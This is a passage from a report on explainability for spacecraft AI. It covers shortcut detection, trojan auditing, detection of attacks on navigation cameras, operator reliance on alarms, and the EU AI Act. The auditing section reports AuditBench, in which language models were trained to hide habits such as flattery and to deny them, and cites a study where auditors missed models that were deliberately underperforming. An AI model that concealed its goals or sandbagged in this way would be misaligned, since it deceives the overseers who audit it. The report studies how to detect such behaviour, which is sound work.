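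Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half of them had trained a model before. The researchers warned some of them about possible shortcuts. These are the median answers for models that did rely on a shortcut:

| Explanation shown | Not warned | Warned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
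| Attribution map | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| Test of named concepts (TCAV) | 3 | 2 |

Only people who had been warned and used TCAV, which measures how much a prediction depends on a concept named in advance, rated the faulty model unfavourably. The other explanations did make people less enthusiastic. But people who saw influential training images gave both the faulty model and the sound model a 3, so the images made them warier without helping them tell the models apart.

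*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) replied that some methods may detect unknown shortcuts, and proposed a way to compare all types of explanation on that task. Some more recent work supports this view, and some disputes it.

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, cast doubt even on the easier task of confirming a suspicion. They put a faint watermark on 80 per cent of dog pictures and 20 per cent of cat pictures, and trained models to tell the animals apart. For comparison, they trained other models on pictures where the watermark was equally common on both animals, and others on pictures with no watermark. Only in the uneven set could the watermark serve as a shortcut for telling the animals apart.

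All the models' attribution maps highlighted the watermark. When it was present, its area received about twice the importance of an average part of the picture, whether the model had learned from the uneven or the even set. The watermark's presence explained between 45 and 67 per cent of the variation in that importance, depending on the method, while the choice of training set explained only 2 or 3 per cent. A simple edge-detection filter, which has no access to the model, produced similar maps, so a highlighted watermark mostly shows that the watermark is easy to see.

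This matters for PINEBERRY's ship-detection service because Clark and colleagues tested two of its six explanation methods, integrated gradients and deconvolution. In a radar image, a ship is often a bright spot on dark water. An explanation map that highlights the ship may look reassuring even if the model relies on something else.

An ordinary test clearly exposed the shortcut. The models trained on the uneven set had an AUC of 0.92 on similar pictures and 0.79 on pictures where the watermark was equally common on both animals. However, someone has to think of the watermark before building that test. Explanations could still suggest possible shortcuts, even if the model turns out not to use many of them, provided that engineers can test each one with little effort.

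Some of the best evidence that explanations can reveal hidden faults comes from sound recordings. These resemble telemetry more than photographs do because they unfold over time. *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025) reports that explanations located coughs planted in recordings of emotional speech with an average AUC of 0.92. In the published example, a model trained without the planted coughs also gave the cough some importance, so false alarms remain a problem.

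Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, went further and looked for shortcuts without naming them beforehand. They trained one model on applause that always came with laughter, another on cars that always came with male speech, and so on for five pairs of sounds. Their program then worked in four steps:

1. Silence short pieces of a clip and find the pieces that affect the model's answer most.
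2. Keep only the most important tenth of the clip and ask six audio-language models to describe it.
3. Have a language model pick out what recurs across 30 clips of the same class.
4. Keep a description if at least three of the six models lead to it.

Performance tests showed that the models had learned four of the five shortcuts. The program named three of them: laughter, male speech and speaking. For birds recorded in wind, it reported only a "continuous sound", which might or might not have led a person to suspect the wind. The model had not learned the fifth shortcut, which paired dogs with clocks, and the program correctly didn't mention clocks. This control suggests that the program does more than list whatever is in the background, but it is only one case, and a ticking clock may be harder to hear than laughter.

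Pooling explanations could work well for telemetry alarms. In the earlier example of a detector that recognises eclipses instead of battery faults, the shortcut would appear in every explained alarm from the archive. If the sun sensor ranked near the top in most of them, an engineer would notice it more easily than in a single report. A pattern that is a shape within a channel would be harder to name, since language models did very badly at describing anomalies in the storage-cluster benchmark. Adebayo and colleagues say it is unclear whether their results carry over to time series. An experiment that planted a shortcut in a telemetry detector would give better evidence on this question than the image or audio studies can.

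### Detecting attacks on spacecraft navigation

Explanations can also help find a fault in an input rather than in the model. ESA's *Explainable Secure Deep Learning Software for Spacecraft GNC Systems* (2024) describes a project at City, University of London, on guidance, navigation and control, in which a second neural network takes explanations as input. Song and Aouf (2021), in *Trust Through Explainability Of AI Based Space Software*, had earlier presented explanations as a way to make a spacecraft's decisions transparent enough to trust.

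The researchers built one model that estimates a spacecraft's position relative to a target and another that lands a vehicle on Mars. They altered the camera images to mislead these models, calculated SHAP values for normal and altered images, and trained detectors to tell the two apart. The Mars figures cover two designs of detector:

| Test | Correct detections |
|---|---|
| Rendezvous, three simulated approaches | 99.2% |
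| Rendezvous, laboratory images altered by computer | 96.3% |
| Rendezvous, physical attack in the laboratory | 80% |
| Simulated Mars landing, attack lasting until touchdown | 96.1–97.9% |
| Simulated Mars landing, brief attack | 90.2–92.9% |

Accuracy fell as the tests became more realistic. It was also lower after brief attacks on the lander, because the detector had to distinguish altered images from unaltered images of places where the lander should not have been. Even 99.2 per cent accuracy may not be enough in practice, because a camera taking one image a second would cause about 28 false alarms an hour if the same error rate applied to normal images. The weakest attacks were harder to detect, but the lander landed successfully in every test of them.

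All the tests used the type of attack on which the detectors had trained, so the detectors might miss a different type. ESA's summary does not compare them with a detector trained directly on the images, so readers cannot tell how much the SHAP values contributed. The researchers had not worked out what the spacecraft should do after an alarm. ECSS also advises against using one learned model to monitor another, as this design does.

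### What access an auditor needs

An auditor can do much more with some kinds of access than with others:

| Access | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Running the model on chosen inputs | LIME, counterfactuals, tests that change one factor, trial-and-error searches for triggers |
| The model's internal numbers | Faster and more precise searches, attributions based on gradients |
| The previous version of the model | Comparisons before and after retraining, and something safe to return to |
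| The training data | Checks for coincidences, such as battery faults only during eclipses |
| Models known to be sound or faulty | Calibrating a method and measuring its false alarms |

PINEBERRY's anomaly service needs only the ability to run the model. In the Trojan Horse Hunt, the two best entries also used the models' internal numbers. Two entries that appear not to have used them had errors of 0.087 and 0.095, about twice the winner's, although the programs differed in other ways too. The scoring formulas in the two best searches compared the suspect model's forecasts with and without the candidate trigger. They did not use the clean model, so an auditor who lacked that earlier version could still have run them.

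The previous version is also useful if an operator finds a trojan. Reese and colleagues report that nobody can yet remove a trojan and be certain that the model is clean, so the operator should go back to a version from before the suspect retraining instead of trying to repair the new one.

More access to a model does not always improve an audit. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models to have hidden habits, such as flattering users or favouring one country's interests, and to deny them. An AI auditor that could only chat with a model identified its habit 35.5 per cent of the time. With tools that generated many varied prompts, it succeeded between 52 and 58 per cent of the time. Tools that read the model's internal numbers helped with some models, but none matched the best prompting tools overall. For the models hardest to audit, nine of the 12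 added tools made the results worse.

Sometimes a tool found the right evidence, but the auditor drew the wrong conclusion from it or wasted effort on false leads. The scoring also raised the success rates by allowing ten guesses per model with no penalty for wrong ones. However, the auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and a stronger one might use the tools better. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite two earlier experiments with human auditors. In one, three of four teams found a hidden objective. In the other, auditors who could only query the models could not identify those that were deliberately underperforming.

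Telemetry forecasters are very different from chatbots, but in both cases the supplier may hold everything an auditor needs. A space agency should therefore settle auditors' access in the contract, before it buys the model. Explanations can also be made to mislead, so auditors should produce their own rather than rely on the supplier's. The agency could test the auditors by mixing the model awaiting approval with a few sound models and a few with planted faults. If the auditors cannot tell the faulty test models from the sound ones, their approval of the real model is very weak evidence that it is sound.

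## Whether explanations help operators trust the right outputs

An auditor can spend weeks examining a model before anyone uses it, but an operations engineer may have only minutes to decide whether an alarm is real. The PINEBERRY team hopes explanations will make the engineer more confident in the detector, but this is useful only if explanations raise confidence in real alarms more than in false ones.

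### Trust, acceptance and appropriate reliance

Trust is an attitude that researchers usually measure with a questionnaire. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (2026) treats trust as the expectation that a system will help people reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they could be harmed. Ideally, people's trust matches how well the system performs.

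Acceptance, also called reliance, is a behaviour that researchers measure by counting how often people follow a system's advice. It can differ from trust. Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, that people may trust a system because it tends to agree with them, or rely on one they distrust because they have no alternative. Appropriate reliance means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, so experimenters can measure it only if they know which advice was right.

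An invented example shows how far these measures can diverge. A detector raises 100 alarms, of which 80 are right. Operators judge them once without explanations and once with them:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right alarms accepted | 70 | 78 |
| Wrong alarms accepted | 12 | 18 |
| All alarms accepted | 82 | 96 |
| Right alarms rejected | 10 | 2 |
| Wrong alarms rejected | 8 | 2 |
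| Correct decisions | 78 | 80 |

With explanations, operators accept 96 alarms instead of 82, but their correct decisions rise only from 78 to 80, and the number of wrong alarms they accept rises by half. They also become worse at telling right alarms from wrong ones. Without explanations, they accept 87.5 per cent of the right alarms and 60 per cent of the wrong ones, a gap of 27.5 points. With explanations, the gap is 7.5 points. Accepting every alarm would also have produced 80 correct decisions.

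Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. Suppose that ignoring a real fault is ten times as harmful as investigating a false alarm. The operators' mistakes then do as much harm as 112 wasted investigations without explanations and 38 with them, but investigating every alarm would waste only 20. Now suppose that operators respond to an alarm by putting the spacecraft into safe mode, and that doing so needlessly is five times as harmful as ignoring a real fault. The total harm then rises from the equivalent of 70 ignored faults without explanations to 92 with them.

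Ten of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed use a finer measure. People first make their own decision, then see the AI's advice and can change their answer. Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to the AI's advice when their first answer was wrong and the advice is right. Relative self-reliance is how often they keep their first answer when it was right and the advice is wrong.

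Suppose that, using the telemetry alone, the operators in the example would have dismissed 30 of the 80 real faults and 15 of the 20 false alarms. Suppose also that they never change their minds when the detector agrees with them. Without explanations, they switch to the detector's view for 20 of the 30 real faults they had missed, so relative AI reliance is 67 per cent. They keep their own view for eight of the 15 false alarms they had recognised, so relative self-reliance is 53 per cent. With explanations, relative AI reliance rises to 93 per cent and relative self-reliance falls to 13 per cent, which means the operators accept more of the detector's correct alarms but reject very few of its false ones.

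### What space professionals want

PINEBERRY's premise that lack of trust keeps AI out of control rooms comes from *AI-based Spacecraft Operations and the Issue of Lacking Trust* (Hülsmann and Förstner, 2023), a survey of space operations professionals in Germany and the rest of Europe. Hülsmann and Förstner describe operators who have little experience of AI and find the models too complex and opaque to understand or trust. They argue that building trust requires evaluating a system's performance, its robustness and how its developers test it, as well as its explainability.

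*Integrating Artificial Intelligence in Human-Rated Spacecraft Systems for Long Duration Spaceflight Missions* (Anderson, 2026) surveyed crews instead of ground staff. Anderson sent the survey to 73 people in NASA's astronaut office and 50 analog astronauts, who take part in simulated missions on Earth, and 25 of the 123 completed it. They considered four situations, including routine checks, a broken carbon dioxide scrubber and a hole in the hull. Depending on the situation, up to 84 per cent wanted the AI's decisions to be fully explainable and up to 92 per cent wanted it to be error-free at least 99 per cent of the time. None of them preferred a fully autonomous AI.

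With only 25 respondents, the difference between 84 and 92 per cent is two people. Anderson calculates a margin of error of 17.6 percentage points, which assumes a random sample. But the respondents were volunteers, and she accepts that people with strong views may have been more likely to answer.

The respondents' comments are more revealing than the percentages. One would be more comfortable with an AI that had beaten human performance, even if it could not fully explain every decision. Another suggested that the AI keep brief records during an emergency and explain its decisions in detail later. Several wanted to train with the AI first, and one wanted its developers to freeze the flight version so that it stayed identical to the version tested on the ground.

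People may also rate explanations highly because a questionnaire mentions them. In *Advancing Intelligent Personal Assistants for Human Spaceflight*, Bensch, Bensch and Nilsson interviewed three astronauts and 12 other spaceflight experts, asking more openly what a voice assistant would need. The four themes that emerged were flexibility, reliability, working without a link to Earth, and feedback through more than one sense, but not explanation. One engineer wanted an assistant to work "ten times out of ten". These experts evidently thought first about whether the assistant would work, though a voice assistant is a different product from an anomaly detector.

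A survey of needs cannot show whether people would use explanations or make better decisions with them. For example, all the experts interviewed for *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* said explanations were useful, but they had seldom asked for one while working with the software, mainly because they were short of time. When they did ask, it was usually because the software disagreed with their first decision. At the fastest pace, they felt they learned more by watching the software than by reading its explanations.

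### Experiments with spacecraft anomalies

The experiments closest to a control room's work use Daphne, a virtual assistant that helps astronauts detect, diagnose and fix faults when they cannot wait for advice from Earth. In *Results from First Laboratory Testing of Virtual Assistant Daphne-AT* (Josan et al., 2022), each participant worked on five simulated anomalies with Daphne and five without it, then completed questionnaires about mental workload, situational awareness and trust in the system. In *Virtual Assistant for Spacecraft Anomaly Resolution* (Josan, Dutta and colleagues, 2025), 12 people also dealt with anomalies with and without Daphne. These comparisons can show the value of having the assistant, but they cannot separate the effect of its explanations from the effect of its diagnoses.

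Dutta, Josan and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Explanations and Accuracy on Human Performance and Trust*, isolated the effect of explanations. They randomly assigned 30 people to an AI agent of high, medium or low accuracy, and each person used the agent in one session with explanations and another without. They recorded how many anomalies people diagnosed correctly and how long it took, and used questionnaires to measure trust, workload, confidence and situational awareness. Performance, trust, confidence and situational awareness were all higher with explanations.

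This is the best direct evidence for PINEBERRY's claim about trust. The task was realistic, and performance improved along with people's attitudes. The agent's accuracy affected performance and people's confidence in their own answers, but it had no significant effect on trust. A space agency needs operators' trust to follow accuracy, and the experiment did not clearly show that it does. However, the groups had only about ten people each, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference.

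The number of correct diagnoses also combines two kinds of success, following good advice and rejecting bad advice. In the alarm example, the number rose from 78 to 80 despite a large increase in accepted errors. Checking whether something similar happened with the agent requires comparing how often people accepted its wrong diagnoses in each session.

A later experiment, *Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?* (Dutta, Josan and colleagues, 2026), compared basic explanations, which described in words how likely each diagnosis was, with advanced ones, which gave numbers and detailed justifications. People performed worse when the diagnosis was uncertain, but the advanced explanations were especially helpful in those cases.

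This makes sense. If Daphne shows a crew a 48 per cent chance of a leaking valve and a 44 per cent chance of a faulty sensor, the crew knows to check the sensor before replacing the valve. A label such as "likely" might not prompt that check. However, the advanced version changed two things at once, so the numbers alone may have produced the benefit. If so, a well-calibrated probability would be a simpler solution than an explanation.

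### Evidence from other fields

The main attempt to combine studies across fields, *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025), examined trust rather than appropriate reliance. It analysed 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.2 between explainability and trust, so differences in explainability account for about 4 per cent (0.2 squared) of the variation in trust. Sixty of the studies measured trust mainly with questionnaires.

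The results behind this average also differ widely between studies. Atf and Lewis attribute about 78 per cent of the variation to real differences rather than chance. Their estimate of the spread implies that the true correlation could range from about zero to 0.4, depending on the setting. They also give two different test statistics for what appears to be the same result, so the second decimal place deserves little weight. The general finding that explanations raise reported trust a little on average is believable.

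The evidence on appropriate reliance is less encouraging. Raees and Papangelis list two common types of explanation, showing people similar examples and showing which inputs mattered, as having no effect on it. PINEBERRY's LIME rankings are of the second type. The methods that helped included getting a second opinion and "cognitive forcing", which makes people think for themselves before they can use the AI's answer. Each of these findings rests on only a few experiments.

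*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found small gains from adding written explanations to advice. Appropriate reliance rose by 2.1 percentage points among people who saw a single piece of advice based on several kinds of input, and by 3.8 points among those who saw the advice broken down by input. People did not override wrong advice measurably less often, which is a better result than in the alarm example. But the effect of explanations on acceptance did not differ significantly between right and wrong advice, so the experiment gives no evidence that people became better at telling them apart. Accepting more advice overall can raise appropriate reliance when most of the advice is right.

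A medical trial shows how this can go wrong. Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* describes a test of four displays for diagnosing skin disease. One gave only the AI's prediction and its confidence. The others added similar images, a heat map of the important areas, or a written explanation from a language model. *Nature Medicine* published the results on 4 August 2026, according to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*.

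When people without medical training judged whether a mole was cancerous, they became more accurate with every kind of explanation, largely because they deferred to an AI that was usually right. Wrong advice from the AI lowered their accuracy more than correct advice raised it. Written explanations produced the most deference, and people who read them were more confident in their wrong answers. They also found vague or generic explanations more convincing. An explanation can therefore look helpful when the model is accurate, even though it makes people less able to resist the model's mistakes.

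### When explanations make an answer easier to check

*Show me the evidence* (2026) divides the remedies for overreliance into two main groups. Some encourage people to consider the evidence themselves, while others help them understand the AI and how reliable it is. The distinction matters for an alarm report because a list of important channels describes the detector, while the engineer needs to know about the spacecraft.

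Checking an AI's output takes effort, and people weigh that effort against the benefit. Raees and Papangelis describe evidence that people overrely on AI less often when a right answer is worth a lot to them. Making outputs easier to check should also reduce overreliance. Suppose an engineer has an hour to deal with 20 alarms, and checking each one takes 15 minutes. The engineer can check four and has to guess about the rest. If a report shows the relevant curves side by side and cuts each check to three minutes, the engineer can check all 20.

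Other explanations are persuasive without making anything easier to check. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) notes that people given long written explanations tend to believe plausible ones without examining their accuracy or logic. It proposes showing supporting explanations only when a user's trust is low. Vague explanations are particularly hard to refute, which may be why the untrained people in the skin trial found them convincing. For example, an engineer told that "the battery is behaving abnormally" has nothing to look up, but could check "the battery warmed by six degrees while its heater was off" against two curves and a command log.

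Even a precise and faithful explanation may leave out the evidence an engineer needs to reject a false alarm. Suppose a satellite turns to a new target and the detector mistakes the manoeuvre for a wheel fault. A report in CoMTE's style would correctly show that the alarm went off because the wheel's speed differed from a normal curve, which makes the alarm look justified. To reject it, the engineer needs the manoeuvre schedule. A report that showed the planned commands next to the wheel's speed would let the engineer dismiss the alarm in seconds.

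Sometimes operators already have the evidence in front of them. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* includes an experiment in which participants acted as air traffic controllers in a simulated airspace. Software suggested ways to resolve conflicts between aircraft, and participants accepted or rejected each suggestion based on their own view of the situation. An explanation for this task might only need to point to the two aircraft and where their paths cross. The certificates and conflict notes that explain rejected schedule requests similarly name the constraints a planner should look at.

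By the same test, some parts of PINEBERRY's services are stronger than others. A highlighted passage lets someone compare a summary with its source. CoMTE's curves help an engineer compare the alarm with normal behaviour, as long as the normal example comes from a comparable part of the mission. A LIME score of 0.6 for battery temperature is much less useful, because the engineer cannot compare that number with anything on the spacecraft. The score may still save time by showing which curve to open first.

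### Experts and tailored reports

Proponents can reply that most of these experiments tested the wrong people and the wrong displays. The review by Raees and Papangelis supports them. Twenty of its 22 experiments used novices, many of them online workers, 45 per cent used tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise, and seven used a simulated AI. Spacecraft engineers, by contrast, know their telemetry well, and Kotowski and colleagues designed their reports with expert users and vary the detail by role.

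In the skin trial, primary care clinicians were more likely than untrained people to recognise the AI's mistakes. One of the researchers explains that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against it, while a beginner may use the explanation to form an opinion. An experienced operations engineer should be closer to the clinician. Expertise may not account for the whole difference, though, because the two groups had different tasks. Clinicians had to list the possible diseases, which is harder than judging whether a mole is cancerous, as the untrained people did.

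This result is also a problem for proponents of explanations, because the clinicians performed best when they saw only the AI's prediction. Their expertise protected them from bad explanations, but good explanations did not help them. Similarly, *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy* (2024) tested several levels of explanation on 28 clinicians working on breast cancer and found that more explanation did not always improve their trust or their diagnoses. However, *Explainable AI improves task performance* (2024) reports that explanations did help people perform better, so the effect probably depends on the task and the display.

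Experts are not always good at catching errors either. DOTmed, a medical trade publication, reports on an experiment in which physicians diagnosed X-rays with advice from an AI. Some saw local explanations, which concern the particular image, and others saw global explanations, which describe how the AI works in general.

| Physicians' accuracy | Local explanations | Global explanations |
|---|---|---|
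| When the AI was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| When the AI was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

If the AI is right 80 per cent of the time, these figures give the physicians an overall accuracy of about 79 per cent with local explanations and 73 per cent with global ones. But when the AI was wrong, the physicians were wrong about three times in four with either kind. PINEBERRY's alarm reports are local explanations, and one of the experiment's co-authors said that radiologists and other doctors both tended to trust the AI more quickly with these, whether or not it was right.

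There is little evidence on experts in space. *Evaluation of Trust in a Virtual Assistant Utilized for Enhancing Crew Autonomy* (Josan, 2024) compared trust in the assistant, Daphne, among 12 people in a laboratory and 16 astronaut-like participants in NASA's Human Exploration Research Analog, a mock spacecraft habitat. The average trust score was 30.67 in the laboratory, 25.95 in the habitat when people worked alone, and 30.60 in the habitat when they worked in groups of four. The difference between the laboratory and people working alone in the habitat is about 1.1 times its standard error, so it could easily be chance. A podcast interview with Daphne's lead researcher (TWiT, 2025) summarises the wider results as large benefits in the laboratory and mixed results with experienced crews. These results concern the whole assistant, not just its explanations, but they are a reason not to assume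 that what helps students will help professionals.

The evidence for tailoring explanations to roles is weaker still. Dutta and colleagues' comparison of basic and advanced explanations shows that the content of a report can matter, but every participant saw both versions rather than one chosen for their role. Kotowski and colleagues do not compare their tailored reports with a standard one. Their design also gives the spacecraft operations manager the shortest explanation, and so the least to check. It would be safer for the manager to receive the conclusion of an engineer who has seen the curves.

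When operators see an explanation may matter as much as its content. In the skin trial, people deferred more to the AI if they saw its explanation before making their own diagnosis. The researchers suggest asking people for a hypothesis first and then using the AI to raise other possibilities. A control centre could do this for alarms that can wait. The engineer would look at the telemetry, record a provisional judgement and then open the report. In an emergency, the engineer would not have time for this and might not have time to read the explanation either.

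PINEBERRY's team could test this with the people it already consults. Ten operations engineers could each judge a mixture of real faults and 20 false alarms, with explanations for half of the false alarms. This would give 100 decisions on false alarms in each condition. If engineers accepted about 60 per cent of false alarms without explanations, the trial could measure a change in that rate to within roughly 14 percentage points. The margin would be somewhat wider because decisions by the same engineer tend to be alike. The trial would easily detect the rise from 60 to 90 per cent in the invented example, but not a rise of five points. The real faults could come from the CATS data, where the times of anomalies are known, and the false alarms from stretches of normal data that trigger the detector.

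## What laws and standards ask for, and whether explanations meet it

A trial with operators would show whether explanations improve decisions. Compliance is a separate question, because a rule can require an explanation even if it does not improve decisions. Kotowski and colleagues expect PINEBERRY's reports to help organisations comply, but do not name any rule the reports would satisfy.

The most important documents for European projects are the ECSS machine learning handbook, which covers space systems but is not binding, and the EU's AI Act, which is binding but was written mainly for other products and services.

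### The ECSS handbook and a planned standard

The requirements in an ECSS standard become binding when a customer such as ESA writes the standard into a contract. ECSS handbooks are supporting material, and the one on AI mostly gives advice. ECSS acknowledges that space agencies have no finished standards for qualifying AI, so each project has to define its own. An agency could copy parts of the handbook into a contract, but it would first have to turn the advice into pass-or-fail requirements.

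That would be difficult for explainability. ECSS advises developers to favour explainable models where possible, but says performance can come first in the applications that gain nothing from explainability. It advises them to start with simple, readable models and move to complicated ones only if the improvement justifies the loss of interpretability. This is close to Rudin's weaker rule, and for the problems with explanation methods the handbook refers readers to a source labelled "STOP-BB", evidently her paper.

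ECSS also warns in the handbook that explanation methods "provide only a partial understanding of the algorithm's behaviour" and that each has its own limitations, so projects should draw conclusions from them carefully. A supplier who submitted attribution reports without describing the method's limits would be ignoring part of this advice.

The ECSS handbook gives some support to PINEBERRY's claim. It describes explainability as especially important for validation, debugging and "program approval", and for any system with a human in the loop. It also names saliency analysis, a kind of attribution, as a way to find the inputs that cause unexpected responses. But it also lists explainability among the main unsolved challenges, because researchers still have to establish the purpose, required properties and limits of explanations, particularly in certification. The handbook includes a rule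 of thumb for F1 scores but no equivalent for explanations.

The handbook treats auditability as a separate quality, which ECSS defines as the extent to which an independent person can examine how a project developed and verified its system. A project achieves this mainly by keeping good records. If nobody recorded which data trained a detector, explaining its alarms would not make up for the missing record.

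ECSS's *Space engineering* handbooks page, which carries a notice from June 2026, still listed the first issue of the machine learning handbook, from November 2024. ECSS revised its binding software standard in April 2025, but not to cover machine learning. The main changes listed in ECSS (2025) include more on security and a new annex on verifying code. The annex is of little help with a model whose behaviour comes from its learned parameters.

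A dedicated standard may follow. In October 2025, a chart by ECSS (2025) listed "Machine learning software engineering, verification and validation" as in production or planned. It was not among the published standards on ECSS's *Space engineering* page, which carries the same June 2026 notice. ECSS also plans to reissue its standards by the end of 2026 in a form that separates requirements from the means of complying with them. This could suit explanations quite well. For example, a standard might require the supplier to investigate which inputs a model depends on, and accept attributions as one means of complying and direct tests on altered inputs as another.

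PINEBERRY's team hopes its catalogues will inform a revision of the handbook. If they do, and the advice later becomes a requirement, the compliance claim could become true. The requirement would still need a test of whether the explanations are accurate, and people who do not supply explanation tools should help write it.

### Which space systems the EU AI Act covers

The AI Act came into force in August 2024, but its parts apply from different dates. Most of its demanding duties fall on those who supply "high-risk" systems (providers) and those who use them (deployers). *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act and postponed those duties. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amendments took effect on 27 July 2026.

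The Act does not apply to AI supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. One satellite often serves both an army and civilian customers, and a detector that monitors such a satellite is not exempt merely because the army buys some of the images. The Act also excludes AI developed and used solely for scientific research. This exclusion might cover some tools for science missions.

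An AI system can be high-risk under the EU AI Act in two ways. The first is if it is a product, or the safety component of a product, that certain EU safety laws cover and an outside body has to assess. Those laws deal with lifts, medical devices and aircraft, among other things, but not spacecraft. The second is if it falls under the list of sensitive uses in Annex III of the Act, which includes the safety of some critical infrastructure. That entry covers digital infrastructure, road traffic, and supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity, but does not name space operations.

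Applied to the functions in this field, these rules give roughly the following results:

| AI function | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting anomalies on an Earth observation satellite | Probably not | The infrastructure entry does not name space operations |
| Detecting anomalies on a public communications satellite | Possibly | Public communications networks can count as critical digital infrastructure |
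| Navigating during docking or landing | Probably not | The listed product laws do not cover spacecraft |
| Scheduling images for customers | Probably not | This is not a listed use |
| Ranking wildfires to decide where to send crews first | Probably | Setting priorities for emergency services is a listed use |

The Act's high-risk rules are meant to protect people's health, safety and rights, not spacecraft. A navigation model therefore probably falls outside them, even if it could destroy a lander. Software on the ground that ranks satellite images of fires probably falls within them because it affects people more directly, though its supplier might avoid the classification by showing that the software only prepares material for a person's own assessment.

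The result for the communications satellite depends on whether its anomaly detector is a "safety component". Under the definition in the European Union's amendments, a component qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. The provider determines the intended purpose, and tools that only assist users, optimise performance or improve efficiency do not have a safety function. According to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), products that only assist users will not automatically face high-risk duties if their failure poses no health or safety risk.

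A supplier could therefore describe its detector as a tool that saves engineers time. This would address the first half of the definition but not the second, because a satellite is property and a missed fault could destroy it. The supplier could reply that the fault caused the loss and the detector only failed to give a warning. That reply is reasonable if engineers still check the telemetry themselves, but weak if they have stopped because they rely on the detector. The strength of the supplier's argument could therefore differ between two control centres that use the same software.

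The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the technical standards that suppliers need were late, so the European Union moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until those dates, nobody can claim that an explanation service is needed to meet a high-risk duty that already applies.

A supplier that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date can also continue to sell the same type and model without meeting the new duties, as long as the design stays unchanged. A significant design change ends this exemption, and it is unclear whether retraining a detector every day counts as one. Updating the learned numbers by a fixed procedure looks more like maintenance, whereas replacing a clustering method with a neural network looks like a new design.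 Suppliers would be wise to settle this with the authorities before relying on the exemption.

Article 4, as amended, already applies more widely. It requires providers and deployers of AI systems to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, taking into account how and where they will use it. They do not have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. This may be the main duty that a commercial control centre in the EU takes on by using an ordinary anomaly detector. It would be sensible for the training to teach engineers what an attribution score does and does not mean, but buying the explanation service would not replace the training.

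### What the Act requires of high-risk systems

If a detector did count as high-risk, its supplier would have several duties that bear on explanations:

| Provision | What it requires | What attribution reports could contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Article 11 and Annex IV | Technical documentation on the system's logic, design choices, data, tests and oversight | A small part |
| Article 12 | Automatic records of events while the system runs | Little, though the system could store them with the records |
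| Article 13 | Enough transparency for deployers to interpret outputs and use them properly | A substantial part, if accurate |
| Article 14 | A design that lets people oversee the system effectively | Some help with interpreting outputs |
| Article 15 | Suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Help with finding faults, but no proof of performance |
| Article 86 | A right for some affected people to an explanation of a decision | Part of the answer, where the right applies |

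Article 13 is the best legal basis for the compliance claim. It requires providers to make a high-risk system "sufficiently transparent" for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately, and to supply instructions covering its accuracy, limitations and the circumstances that could create risks. Where applicable, the instructions must also describe the system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output. PINEBERRY's anomaly service could clearly provide such information.

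Article 13 does not require a post-hoc explanation of every output. A supplier might meet it with a readable model, or with a clear account of what the anomaly score measures, how often alarms are wrong and which operating modes the tests did not cover. An engineer deciding how much to trust an alarm could find the false-alarm rate during manoeuvres more useful than a ranking of channels.

The instructions must also be complete and correct, so a bad explanation could make compliance harder. A supplier who tells engineers that the scores show "why the detector raised the alarm" misleads them if a different filler would reverse the ranking of those scores. The instructions should therefore name the filler and report how well the explanation method performed on detectors whose workings were known.

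People who speak of a "right to explanation" often mean Article 86. It applies when a deployer uses the output of a system listed in Annex III to make a decision with legal or similarly significant effects on a person. If that person believes the decision harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and the main elements of the decision.

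The right to an explanation in Article 86 has almost no bearing on spacecraft operations. It belongs to affected people, not to operators or assessors, and it excludes the systems in Annex III's infrastructure entry. So even if an anomaly detector for a communications satellite were classed as high-risk under that entry, nobody could use Article 86 to demand an explanation of its alarms.

Suppose a fire service using the wildfire system sends its crews to another fire first and a family loses its house. If the decision met the conditions of Article 86, the family could ask what part the AI played. They would need to know how the system ranked the two fires, whether the dispatcher followed the ranking, and what else the dispatcher considered. Most of that information would come from the fire service's records, and very little from a map of the pixels that made the model report smoke.

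The amendments postpone the rules on classification and the duties of suppliers and deployers, but not Article 86. The right it grants depends on a system being high-risk, so people probably cannot use it until the postponed rules apply.

According to the European Union, the high-risk rules address bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor accuracy or robustness, vulnerability to attack, and lack of transparency. Attributions deal most directly with lack of transparency. They might help an engineer investigate the other risks, but a supplier would have to demonstrate accuracy and robustness by testing. The Act addresses bias that could harm people, for example through discrimination. Uneven performance between two reaction wheels is a legitimate engineering concern, but PINEBERRY's promise of "fair factors" does not correspond to any duty in the Act to make their performance equal.

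### Rules borrowed from aviation, and the space treaties

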